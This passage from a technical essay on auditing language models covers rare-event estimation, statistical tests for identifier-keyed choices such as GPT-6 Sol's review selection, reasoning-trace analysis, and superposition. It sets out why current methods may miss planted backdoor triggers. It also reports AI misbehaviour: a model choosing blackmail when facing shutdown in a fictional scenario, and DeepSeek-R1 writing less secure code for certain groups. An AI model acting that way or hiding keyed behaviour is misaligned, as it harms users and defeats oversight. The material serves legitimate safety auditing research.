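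Each estimate takes little compute, so they could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok 3, write 25 versions of each request without trying to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. When Phi-4 was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, that probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A careful estimate of $q(x)$ for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its value for a near-identical prompt.

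The auditor needs the model's weights to make the less safe version. That version must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the real model can, or the estimate will leave some out. Blending in the original model guarantees this in theory, but 500 draws may still miss an answer that the modification did not make more likely. Suppose the model in the table had a harmful answer C, with probability 0.0001 in both versions. The true rate would be 0.0002, but in 95% of audits C would never be drawn and the estimate would be about 0.0001. In the other 5%, C would get a weight of 1 and the estimate would be at least 0.002. The average over many audits would be right, but an auditor usually runs only one, and she could not tell from her sample that C was missing.

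### Spending effort on promising partial answers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) interrupt an unaltered model while it writes and spend more of the computing budget on partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour.

Suppose a model has written eight partial answers to a harmful request, each with a weight of 1/8. It has begun to refuse in seven and to comply in one. To sample both groups equally, the method makes four copies of the complying answer, each with a weight of 1/32, and keeps four of the seven refusals, chosen at random, each with a weight of 7/32. The original model then continues all eight. If just one of the four copies and none of the refusals ends up harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 1/32. Repeating this step at many checkpoints lets the method sample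 much rarer outcomes.

The total weight of each group stays the same at every checkpoint, so the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped. But the grouping determines how often the method finds anything. In one test, a small model that writes children's stories had to continue a prompt, and the rare event was a toxic story. Its rate was about 1 in 80,000, and each run had a budget of 14,336 samples. The figures for plain sampling here follow from that rate:

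| How the method grouped partial stories | Runs that estimated zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| By internal activity at first, then by toxicity score | 2.9% | 2.2 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | 5.9% | 0.4 times |
| At random | 91.2% | 0.2 times |
| Plain sampling | about 84% | 1 |

The toxicity score worked badly on its own because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is going. The network's internal activity gave an earlier indication. Even the best grouping only about doubled the efficiency. The typical error of a single run was larger than the rate being estimated, so an auditor would have to average many runs.

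Liu and colleagues also tried Angell and colleagues' method on the same story task. Its average estimate was 35% too high, compared with 4% for the best weighted ensemble they reported. This difference may mean little, because the reference rate came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million ordinary draws. It could easily be off by a quarter. On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where the events were more common and the reference rate was better, the weighted ensemble came closer to the reference than Angell and colleagues' method in all three reported categories, though with only five runs each.

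With the weighted ensemble, an auditor can also rescore old answers when people widen the definition of harm after the test. On another story prompt, a looser definition of toxicity raised the true rate from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. The reused weighted samples gave an estimate close to the new rate, while those from Angell and colleagues' method gave less than half of it, because that method had concentrated on the original definition.

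### Searching for rare prompts

When behaviour depends on the prompt, the auditor has to search among prompts instead of answers. Wu and Hilton studied this in very small transformers at temperature zero in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They drew each prompt's tokens at random from a known distribution and asked how often the model would output a particular token next. They used about four billion prompts to measure the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but gave each estimation method only 65,536 prompts.

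Importance sampling worked best. It oversampled prompts that raised the target token's score, then reweighted them as in the table above. But it has to find some prompts that produce the behaviour. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), such searches often found none for the rarest targets and gave an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding an example. They recorded the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. Their 65,536 records gave more than four billion combinations, and they counted how many would have produced the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true, and it did worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends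 to overestimate the rarest events. Their method, which moves through internal activity in steps towards the target, was less biased. They point out that an auditor concerned about catastrophe may still prefer the overestimate, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

The stepwise idea also works for an outsider who can only send prompts. Suppose a company worries about prompts that make its model write endlessly. The auditor tries 200 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, and generates variations on them that produce answers at least as long. She then keeps the top 10% of those and repeats the process. If 20% of the current prompts produce answers of the dangerous length after three such cuts, the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati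 and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained some estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues needed a precise distribution of prompts to define a probability, so they built artificial prompts from random numbers with the help of another language model. Changing that helper model changed the results. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

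### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen

A company may test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst prompts in the test to predict how bad the worst prompts in deployment will be.

Jones and colleagues rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. They assume the Gumbel pattern and convert each prompt's probability $q$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$. If the assumption holds, the scores of the worst prompts rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

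In this made-up example, $-\ln q$ shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, which is the same as a constant rise in $\psi$:

| Number of prompts | $-\ln q$ for the worst prompt | Probability $q$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | Forecast |

The same line also forecasts how many prompts will exceed a chosen level of risk, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment will be bad. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. For example, ten thousand prompts that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bad answer will almost certainly produce at least one bad answer.

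Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large.

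Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which isn't true of attackers who learn from their failures.

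Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that when the worst cases don't follow the assumed pattern, fitting a line to the top ten scores normally overestimates risk, which is the safer error. In real conversations from a public collection, the shape of the extremes varied greatly with the measure, such as answer length or toxicity. Several measures had a natural ceiling, which made the line predict too much.

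The forecast can be dangerously wrong when the test happens to miss a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, a small program had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. A test set contained 0.15 such grids on average and a deployment about three, so 86% of tests would contain none, while 95% of deployments would contain at least one. When a test contains none, the forecast depends entirely on the easy grids. A similar experiment used a language model that had to keep a password secret. In one example, the forecast for the worst prompt works out to a 35% chance of revealing the password, when the true figure was 93%.

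Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no other curve can fix this, because the test data contain no information about the missing prompts. They instead trained the models to make their failures easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error on a logarithmic scale about 60-fold, making the typical error about eight times smaller. However, their training data included the rare kind of prompt, so someone already had to know about it.

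### Whether these methods would find a hidden key

All the methods that improve on plain sampling use more common failures to find rare ones. A prompt that occasionally gets a harmful answer often resembles another that gets one more frequently. But if a model has been trained to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, there may be no more common failure to start from, because the model can behave normally until a prompt contains the whole phrase.

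Suppose the refund model approves any claim that contains such a phrase, however fraudulent. Here is what each method would do if the auditor doesn't know the phrase:

| Method | What guides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Nothing | Finds the behaviour only if a test claim happens to contain the phrase |
| Importance sampling over answers | A version of the model that misbehaves more often | May reveal other bad approvals, but weakening the model's refusals need not activate the planted rule |
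| Weighted ensemble | Partial answers that look riskier | No partial answer leads to the planted behaviour, so grouping doesn't help |
| Stepwise search over prompts | Claims that get slightly worse answers | Near misses get normal answers, so there are no steps to follow |
| Forecasting | The ten worst prompts | Extends a line from unrelated failures |

Liu and colleagues' random grouping gives some idea of how much worse the estimates get without the guide. With no useful information about which stories were turning toxic, 91% of runs estimated zero, which was worse than plain sampling. A low estimate from any of these methods is therefore much better evidence against ordinary failures than against planted ones.

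A key that turns up by chance, such as one seed in 1,000, is easier to find, and plain sampling with fresh seeds is enough. Importance sampling could be worse here because it uses the model's own probabilities, so it would miss a key hidden in a tampered sampler. Some planted triggers may also be imprecise. If training taught the model to respond weakly to similar phrases, a stepwise search could follow those weak responses towards the trigger, though an auditor can't count on them.

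Estimating a probability without finding an example looks more promising in principle. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs a hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating how often that hash would occur is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers. They suggest testing a model on a distribution so broad that it includes every possible input, and checking whether the estimated probability of a catastrophe is above zero. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident. For a phrase with 128 random bits, the auditor would have to distinguish a probability of about $10^{-39}$ from zero, whereas the rarest events in their experiments had a probability of $10^{-9}$. A planted rule could also easily violate the assumption that parts of the network's activity vary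 independently.

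## Testing whether choices depend on something they should ignore

To catch a refund system that picks claims for review by account number, an auditor has to check whether its choices change with the account number, which they should ignore, because counting reviews won't expose the problem. She needs permission to send the system her own inputs, but she doesn't need the model's weights or seeds.

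In September 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen "at random, independently of their content" (*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, 2026). Each request had a one-sentence summary and a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9, then a to f). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 requests. A correct system would select about ten on average and 17 or more about 3% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a fault.

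### Sending the same input twice

The auditor starts by sending each of a few dozen inputs twice, with fresh seeds, and counting how often the two answers agree. If every answer is an independent draw that comes out as "yes" with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

because both answers must be yes or both must be no. At $q=1/3$ this is 56%. Agreement above that level means that the probability of a yes varies from one input to another, and the expected excess is twice the variance of that probability. If a rule fixes every answer, agreement reaches 100%.

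With 64 pairs, the measured agreement varies by about 6 percentage points by chance, so large effects are easy to detect. In a task with a target of one third, GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer twice for 92% of 64 identifiers. Ezaki and colleagues compared this with about 50%, rather than the 56% implied by the one-third target, because they had chosen identifiers that would produce a yes about half the time.

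When the target selection rate is 1%, two independent answers to the same request agree 98% of the time by chance, so the auditor should resend only the requests that the system selected. A random policy would select about 1% of them again, while a fixed rule would select them all.

Repeating the same input doesn't identify the key, because every part of the input stays the same. The model may be responding to the substance of a request rather than its number. Reusing a seed also produces perfect agreement, and repetition doesn't reveal a key in the seed itself.

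### Testing candidate keys

Next, the auditor lists every input to the model that shouldn't affect its choices. She starts with identifiers because business software is full of them. GitHub numbers its issues, Zendesk numbers its tickets, and Slack builds message identifiers partly from the time. She should also list dates, counters, seeds and any other random-looking numbers.

Audits should also test whether choices depend on irrelevant wording. In one experiment without identifiers, GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on irrelevant Japanese subject lines about stationery. The choices changed when either the line's length or the code number of its first character was divisible by three. Only five of the 32 colour words that opened the lines began with such a character, so Sol may have been reacting to those five words rather than to arithmetic.

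For each field she picks a few simple features, such as whether a number is low in its range, what remainder it leaves, and how it ends. She can then run a permutation test on each feature, shuffling the identifiers among the requests. The effect she measures might be the review rate for low identifiers minus the rate for the others. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles give an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

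$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Many programs don't add one to both the numerator and the denominator when they calculate a permutation p-value, which allows a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero by chance, and no later correction can remove them.

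An auditor who tests 20 features that don't affect the model's choices will flag one on average at the 5% level, so she needs to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, *Bonferroni*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for 20 features. The smallest possible p-value from $m$ shuffles is $1/(m+1)$, so she needs at least 399 shuffles per feature to reach that threshold. Her count of tests has to include the features she tried and dropped.

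If she has several answers for each identifier, she should shuffle the identifiers and keep each one's answers together. Otherwise, five identical answers to one unusual request count as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Changing one field and holding the rest fixed

A field can predict a model's choices without influencing them. If a company issues account numbers in order, low numbers belong to its earliest customers, whose claims may differ in other ways. So the auditor takes one claim, changes only the account number, and sends each version to the model several times.

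CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test like this. The security company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, varying only a phrase about the customer. It tried 121 versions of the phrase and ran each prompt five times. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

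Each version got only 250 answers. A gap that large between two such groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so on its own it wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for 121 versions. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one gap, because mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong also led to less secure code, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed the same biases more strongly.

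### Confirming the rule on new data

A rule that an auditor finds by searching her data will usually fit that data better than new data. She therefore writes the rule down, then collects new requests to test it on before she reports it.

In Ezaki and colleagues' first batch of 1,008 review requests, GPT-6 Sol selected nine. Five had identifiers in the lowest 1% of the possible range, a pattern the researchers had predicted. The other four had identifiers whose last 16 bits were in the lowest 1% of possible values, a pattern the researchers noticed only afterwards. They then tested both patterns on new requests. Some of these had identifiers designed to fit one pattern or neither, and another 1,008 had random identifiers.

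| Identifier | Selected in first batch | Selected among designed requests | Selected among new ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole value in the lowest 1% | 5 of 6 | 41 of 48 | 17 of 18 |
| Only the final digits in the lowest 1% | 4 of 13 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 7 |
| Neither | 0 of 989 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 983 |

The new ordinary requests are the ones in which Sol selected 17. All 17 were among the 18 with low identifiers, and it selected none of the other 990. There are 18 ways to choose 17 requests from those 18, and about $2.8 \times 10^{36}$ ways to choose 17 from all 1,008. If Sol had picked its 17 at random, the probability of this result would be

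$$\frac{18}{\binom{1008}{17}} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{-36}$$

The experimenters had fixed this rule in advance, so it needs no correction, and correcting for a million rules would make no practical difference.

The final-digits rule had also looked convincing in the first batch. Four random picks from the 1,002 requests without a low identifier would all fall among those 13 only about once in 58 million tries. But on new requests the effect shrank to 3 in 48, too small to pass the test the experimenters had set. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the first result, because nobody searched through millions of rules. The new batch used newly written summaries, and Sol may use the final digits only in some contexts. Either way, an auditor who reported both rules from the first batch would have badly overstated one of them.

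The other three models failed differently. In the first batch, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected no requests, Claude Sonnet 5 selected two and GPT-6 Luna selected four. When requests had no identifier, none of the four models selected any in 384 answers.

### How six models turned identifiers into choices

Ezaki and colleagues first identified these rules in a group task. Each agent had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in a round. If $f$ is the fraction of the group that takes part and $q$ the target, the group's loss is $(f-q)^2$. The prompt included no instruction to choose randomly, but independent draws with probability $q$ are a natural comparison. Each agent also saw an irrelevant subject line and a field called "agent_id" with a random identifier.

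Two rules explained much of what the models did:

- **Threshold.** Treat the identifier as a number, divide it by the largest possible value, and take part if the result is below $q$. An identifier that begins with 382e is about 22% of the way up the range, so at $q=1/3$ the agent takes part. One that begins with b482 is at about 71%, so the agent stays out.
- **Divisibility.** Take part if the number is divisible by $1/q$. At $q=1/3$ this is easy to check, because a hexadecimal number leaves the same remainder on division by three as the sum of its digits.

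The experimenters chose 64 identifiers for which the rules agreed as often as they disagreed, and tried four targets from one half to one fifth. For each rule, the table gives the participation rate when the rule predicts taking part minus the rate when it doesn't, averaged over the targets. A model that always follows a rule scores 1 on that rule.

| Model, with reasoning on | Threshold effect | Divisibility effect | Same answer twice at $q=1/3$ |
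|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.80 | −0.06 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.70 | −0.09 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.11 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.31 | 0.23 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.02 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 69% |

Claude's divisibility effect was 0.50 at a target of one third, but Claude rarely took part at the lower targets. With reasoning off, Sol, Luna and Claude followed neither rule, so the dependence came from reasoning. Different models can also share a rule. Given the same identifier, Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for independent draws.

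Varying the dates in the identifiers gave a sharper test. Identifiers in the common UUIDv7 format begin with their creation time, so their values rise slowly over the years. The experimenters made identifiers dated 2016, 2026 and 2036, which lie at about 1/194, 1/157 and 1/135 of the range, and set targets between 1/220 and 1/120. Under the threshold rule, an agent takes part only when its identifier is below the target. Sol took part 95% of the time when its identifier was below the target and 0.5% of the time otherwise. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the same pattern more weakly.

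### Groups that share an identifier

The single-agent results let the experimenters predict how groups of four would behave at a target of one third. They ran 64 groups for each arrangement of identifiers.

| Identifiers | Sol agents taking part | Sol groups in which all four chose alike | Loss for Sol | Loss for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, in theory | 33% | 21% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
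| A random one for each agent | 36% | 13% | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| One random one for the whole group | 36% | 91% | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| UUIDv7s from the same millisecond | 95% | 78% | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | 57% | 0% | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| None | 24% | 39% | 0.067 | 0.111 |

Four independent agents have an expected loss of $q(1-q)/4$, or 0.056. If they all follow one shared key, they act as a single agent and the expected loss is $q(1-q)$, or 0.222, which is close to the observed loss. This fault can't be detected from the participation rate, which was 36% with both private and shared identifiers. With UUIDv7s, the identifiers differ but their leading digits are the same and low, so almost every agent takes part, and a simple count of participants is enough to detect the fault.

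For Sol, the forecasts were 0.197 for the shared identifier and 0.376 for the UUIDv7s, so an auditor can learn a good deal about a group by testing one agent. The forecast for the numbers 1 to 4 was badly wrong. These numbers are almost zero when read as 128-bit values, so the threshold rule implies that every agent takes part, but Sol's agents took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively. None of these agents had a reason to coordinate secretly, and deliberate coordination needs separate tests.

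### New labels, new instructions and supplied numbers

Renaming the "agent_id" field to "record_id" reduced the threshold effect from 0.84 to 0.38 for Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini. A shared record identifier still raised Sol's group loss from 0.055 to 0.149, while most Gemini agents stopped taking part. When agents saw both a private agent identifier and a shared record identifier, they mostly used the private one, which kept the loss low.

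Adding an instruction for the agents to take part with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others, helped only partly. With a shared identifier, all four agents still made the same choice in 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's, compared with 18% and 40% for independent agents with the same participation rates. Without any identifier, Sol took part 3% of the time and Gemini never did. In the review task, telling the models not to use any field of the request removed the dependence, but only because all four models stopped selecting requests.

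Supplying a random number worked much better. The experimenters added a field called "random_draw" to the review requests, with no instructions for its use. Four models followed it in 383 of 384 answers and ignored low identifiers when the draw was high. On another 1,008 requests, each model followed the draw at least 1,004 times. Only six of those draws were below 1%. All four models selected all six, but a model that misses 39% of such cases could still do that. This is one more reason to have trusted code make the selection.

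The experimenters had written down 89 predictions before collecting the data, and 21 failed:

| Prediction | Failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold users keep the rule at $q=1/2$ | 4 | The effect was 0.33 for Sol and near zero for the Gemini settings. |
| Luna follows divisibility | 1 | It mixed both rules. |
| Sol and Gemini select too many UUIDv7 requests written with hyphens | 4 | They selected none. |
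| Gemini selects low identifiers for review | 1 | The effect was only 0.04. |
| Luna's review rate is clearly below 1% | 1 | The upper limit was 1.01%. |
| Strong dependence survives a new label and shorter wording together | 4 | It weakened in both models. |
| Gemini's threshold effect stays clearly above 0.3 when told to randomise | 1 | It was 0.38, with a lower limit of 0.28. |
| Sol's final-digits rule holds on new requests | 1 | It selected 3 of 48. |
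| Dependence on subject lines varies with language as expected | 4 | The expected differences did not appear. |

Some failures have a plausible explanation. At a target of one half, 80% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned odd and even numbers, so the models had probably switched to an easier rule. Hyphens may have helped Sol recognise a UUIDv7 as a timestamp. Without hyphens, Sol selected 37 of 48 requests with these identifiers for review at a 1% target. A rule found in one format may not hold in another, so auditors should test the exact prompt and identifiers in use. Such tests are affordable, since all the paid runs of this project together cost about $265.

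These findings are limited because each study was a single run on synthetic requests, mostly with one prompt wording, and the providers could change most of the models without renaming them.

### Finding where the reasoning settled the choice

If a model reasons in text before it answers, the auditor can find the point where the choice became fixed. She cuts the reasoning off after a certain sentence and lets the model continue from there many times.

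Suppose a model must send 1% of claims to review. For one claim, it writes three sentences: that it needs a source of chance, that it will use the first two hexadecimal digits of the claim's identifier, and that these are 01, or 1 out of 256, which is below 1%. It then sends the claim to review. If we regenerate the text from just before the second sentence, 60 of 100 continuations might end in review, because the model uses the final digits in the other 40. If we regenerate from just after that sentence, every continuation ends in review, so the choice of digits settled the outcome.

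*Thought Anchors* (2025) turned this idea into a measure. Under this measure, a sentence is important if the answers change when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps mattered more than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations.

A method that takes less compute is to cut the reasoning short and force an immediate answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence on mathematics, science and logic problems. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so a single sentence usually settled the answer. That sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way in a Gemma model. Later text had little influence: when they altered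 a fifth of the numbers after that sentence, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it.

Choices of action may settle less abruptly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the same gpt-oss-20b navigate a text maze and forced it to move at many points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across nine open models. An auditor who reads only the closing justification is often reading text that the model wrote after the choice was fixed.

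Deleting a sentence once may not be enough, because the model can write the same idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept regenerating the reasoning until the idea stayed out. They used a fictional scenario in which a model faces shutdown and can blackmail the executive responsible. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect. A motive stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily cause the choice.

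The same researchers developed a test for influences that a model's written reasoning never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected responses whose reasoning led to that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they moved the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump, because the hint had biased many small steps in the reasoning.

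An auditor can do the same with identifiers by moving reasoning that the model wrote for one claim into an otherwise identical prompt with another account number. If the choice still matches the reasoning, the original account number affected the choice through that reasoning. If the choice changes to match the new number, the model is still using the number when it answers. The auditor should use text the model wrote, because Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had much smaller effects and could make a real influence look weak.

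Regenerating 100 times from each sentence of a 50-sentence text takes 5,000 runs. The auditor also needs the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it. For closed models, she may get only summaries of the reasoning. In the first batch of review requests, OpenAI returned a summary for about a third of Sol's answers. Some choices also don't show up in the reasoning. CrowdStrike saw DeepSeek-R1 write detailed plans for code requested on behalf of the Falun Gong and then refuse in its final answer. For these cases, changing the input remains the better test.

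### Keyed is not the same as malicious

GPT-6 Sol's dependence on identifiers shows that its selection was not random, but it doesn't show a hidden aim, and none was evident. When the target fell from 1% to 0.5%, Sol's cut-off fell with it, as one would expect if Sol was trying to follow the policy using whatever variation it could find. Gu and colleagues found that leading models can imitate a simple pseudorandom generator, but the model still needs a seed. If it handles each request separately, it has no memory of the last one, so the identifier is an obvious choice of seed.

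The result can still do harm. Under a true 1% policy, someone who submits 300 requests has a 95% chance of at least one review. If that person knows Sol's rules and controls the identifiers, the chance is at most about 67%, based on the upper confidence limit for the requests that Sol passed over, and may be close to zero.

Training data can also create a trigger for harmful behaviour by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful, although the training data had contained only recipes. In another experiment, they mixed deliberately insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.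 Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were harmful, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a programming template.

CrowdStrike interprets its own results similarly. It says it can't establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. A more plausible explanation is that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line left it with negative associations that spread to unrelated work.

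To support an accusation, an auditor needs evidence of who benefits and who could have arranged it. If the claims that escape review come mostly from one supplier, and that supplier chooses its own claim numbers, that is much more serious than a preference for low numbers that favours nobody. Records of who changed the training data or the prompt could add evidence of intent, as ticket purchases did in the Hot Lotto case. A cut-off at exactly the requested rate has an innocent explanation, but a list of a dozen unrelated account numbers is harder to explain. The auditor can also supply a proper random number. Sol dropped its rule as soon as it had one, but a rule that somebody planted to protect certain claims might well persist.

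Sometimes a choice is *supposed* to depend on an identifier. When a request passes through several programs, engineers keep a record of each step, together called a trace, and save only a sample of traces to reduce costs. If five programs each kept 1% of requests independently, all five would keep the same request only once in ten billion. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification for such records, therefore has every program use the same random value $R$, a whole number from 0 to $2^{56}-1$. A program that samples with probability $p$ keeps its part of the trace if

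$$R \ge (1-p)\,2^{56}$$

Any request that passes the test at 1% also passes at 25%, so programs with different rates still save overlapping samples. This is a threshold rule much like Sol's, but the specification states the rule and where the value comes from. $R$ can come from the last 14 hexadecimal digits of the trace's identifier, which OpenTelemetry requires to be random, so the identifier can still start with a timestamp.

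A published rule of this kind suits cost control, where nobody gains from predicting the choice. For refund reviews, the company would need to keep part of the rule secret. It could do this by hashing the claim number with a secret seed, as in the daily commitment scheme. A resubmitted claim then gets the same decision as long as the seed stays the same.

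## Looking inside the network for a hidden key

A refund model that picks claims by account number has to compute something from that number, and an auditor who can read the model's weights can look for the calculation. Each *neuron* in the model multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks often don't have a separate neuron for each job, so the auditor may not find a single neuron responsible for the calculation.

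A *feature* is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called *superposition*. In *computation in superposition*, the network also computes more new features than it has neurons. This matters to an auditor because a keyed rule often combines features, as in "this claim is large and its account number is low", and the network has to compute that combination as a new feature.

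### A hundred neurons for one pair

Suppose a network has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and must compute the logical AND of every pair, meaning whether both inputs are "yes". One neuron can handle one pair by adding the two inputs (1 for yes, 0 for no) and subtracting 1. This method needs 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a way to share the neurons when few inputs are active at once:

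1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs.
2. Have each neuron add up its active inputs and subtract 1, so that it outputs zero unless at least two of them are active.
3. To read the AND of a pair, average the outputs of all the neurons that watch both inputs.

With 10,000 neurons and a 0.1 chance of connecting each input to each neuron, about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 neurons watch any given pair. Their average comes out as follows:

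| Active inputs | Output of the 100 neurons | Reading | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair | 1 from each | 1.0 | 1 |
| Both members and a third input | 2 from the ten or so that also watch the third, 1 from the rest | 1.1 | 1 |
| One member and a third input | 1 from about ten, 0 from the rest | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two inputs outside the pair | 1 from about one neuron, 0 from the rest | 0.01 | 0 |

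The extra 0.1 is *interference*, the error that features cause in one another when they share neurons. It is usually between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on which third input is active. A cut-off at 0.5 still separates yes from no in all four rows. But if one member of the pair is active along with five inputs from outside it, the reading averages 0.5 and the answer is about equally likely to be yes or no.

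Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed limit on active inputs, it is enough for the number of neurons to grow as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this power alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Keeping every error below 0.1 multiplies that by roughly another 100, which gives more than one neuron per pair of inputs. The proof covers the worst case in very large networks and is a poor guide to how many neurons a real network would need.

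### How much fits into a network

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons could possibly be enough. In their version of the task, somebody picks any list of $F$ pairs, in any order, and sets the weights so that the network outputs those ANDs in that order. The smallest sufficient number of neurons, $n$, then satisfies

$$a\sqrt{F\log F}\;\le\;n\;\le\;b\sqrt{F}\,\log F$$

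where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

The lower bound comes from counting. Different lists need different weights, and $F$ outputs can stand in $F!$ different orders, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 F!$ bits. For a million ANDs that is about 18.5 million bits. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so at 8 bits per weight it would need $n$ to be at least 1,520. Adler and Shavit prove that a bound of the same form holds even if the network may get some inputs wrong. They prove the upper bound by building a network that gets every AND right when at most two inputs are active, and they extend it to more active inputs by using a larger network.

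Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons, while the number it can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of the number of neurons.

Hänni and colleagues' network doesn't contradict the lower bound, even though it handles all pairs with far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that the network always computes the same list, so its weights don't have to record which list to compute.

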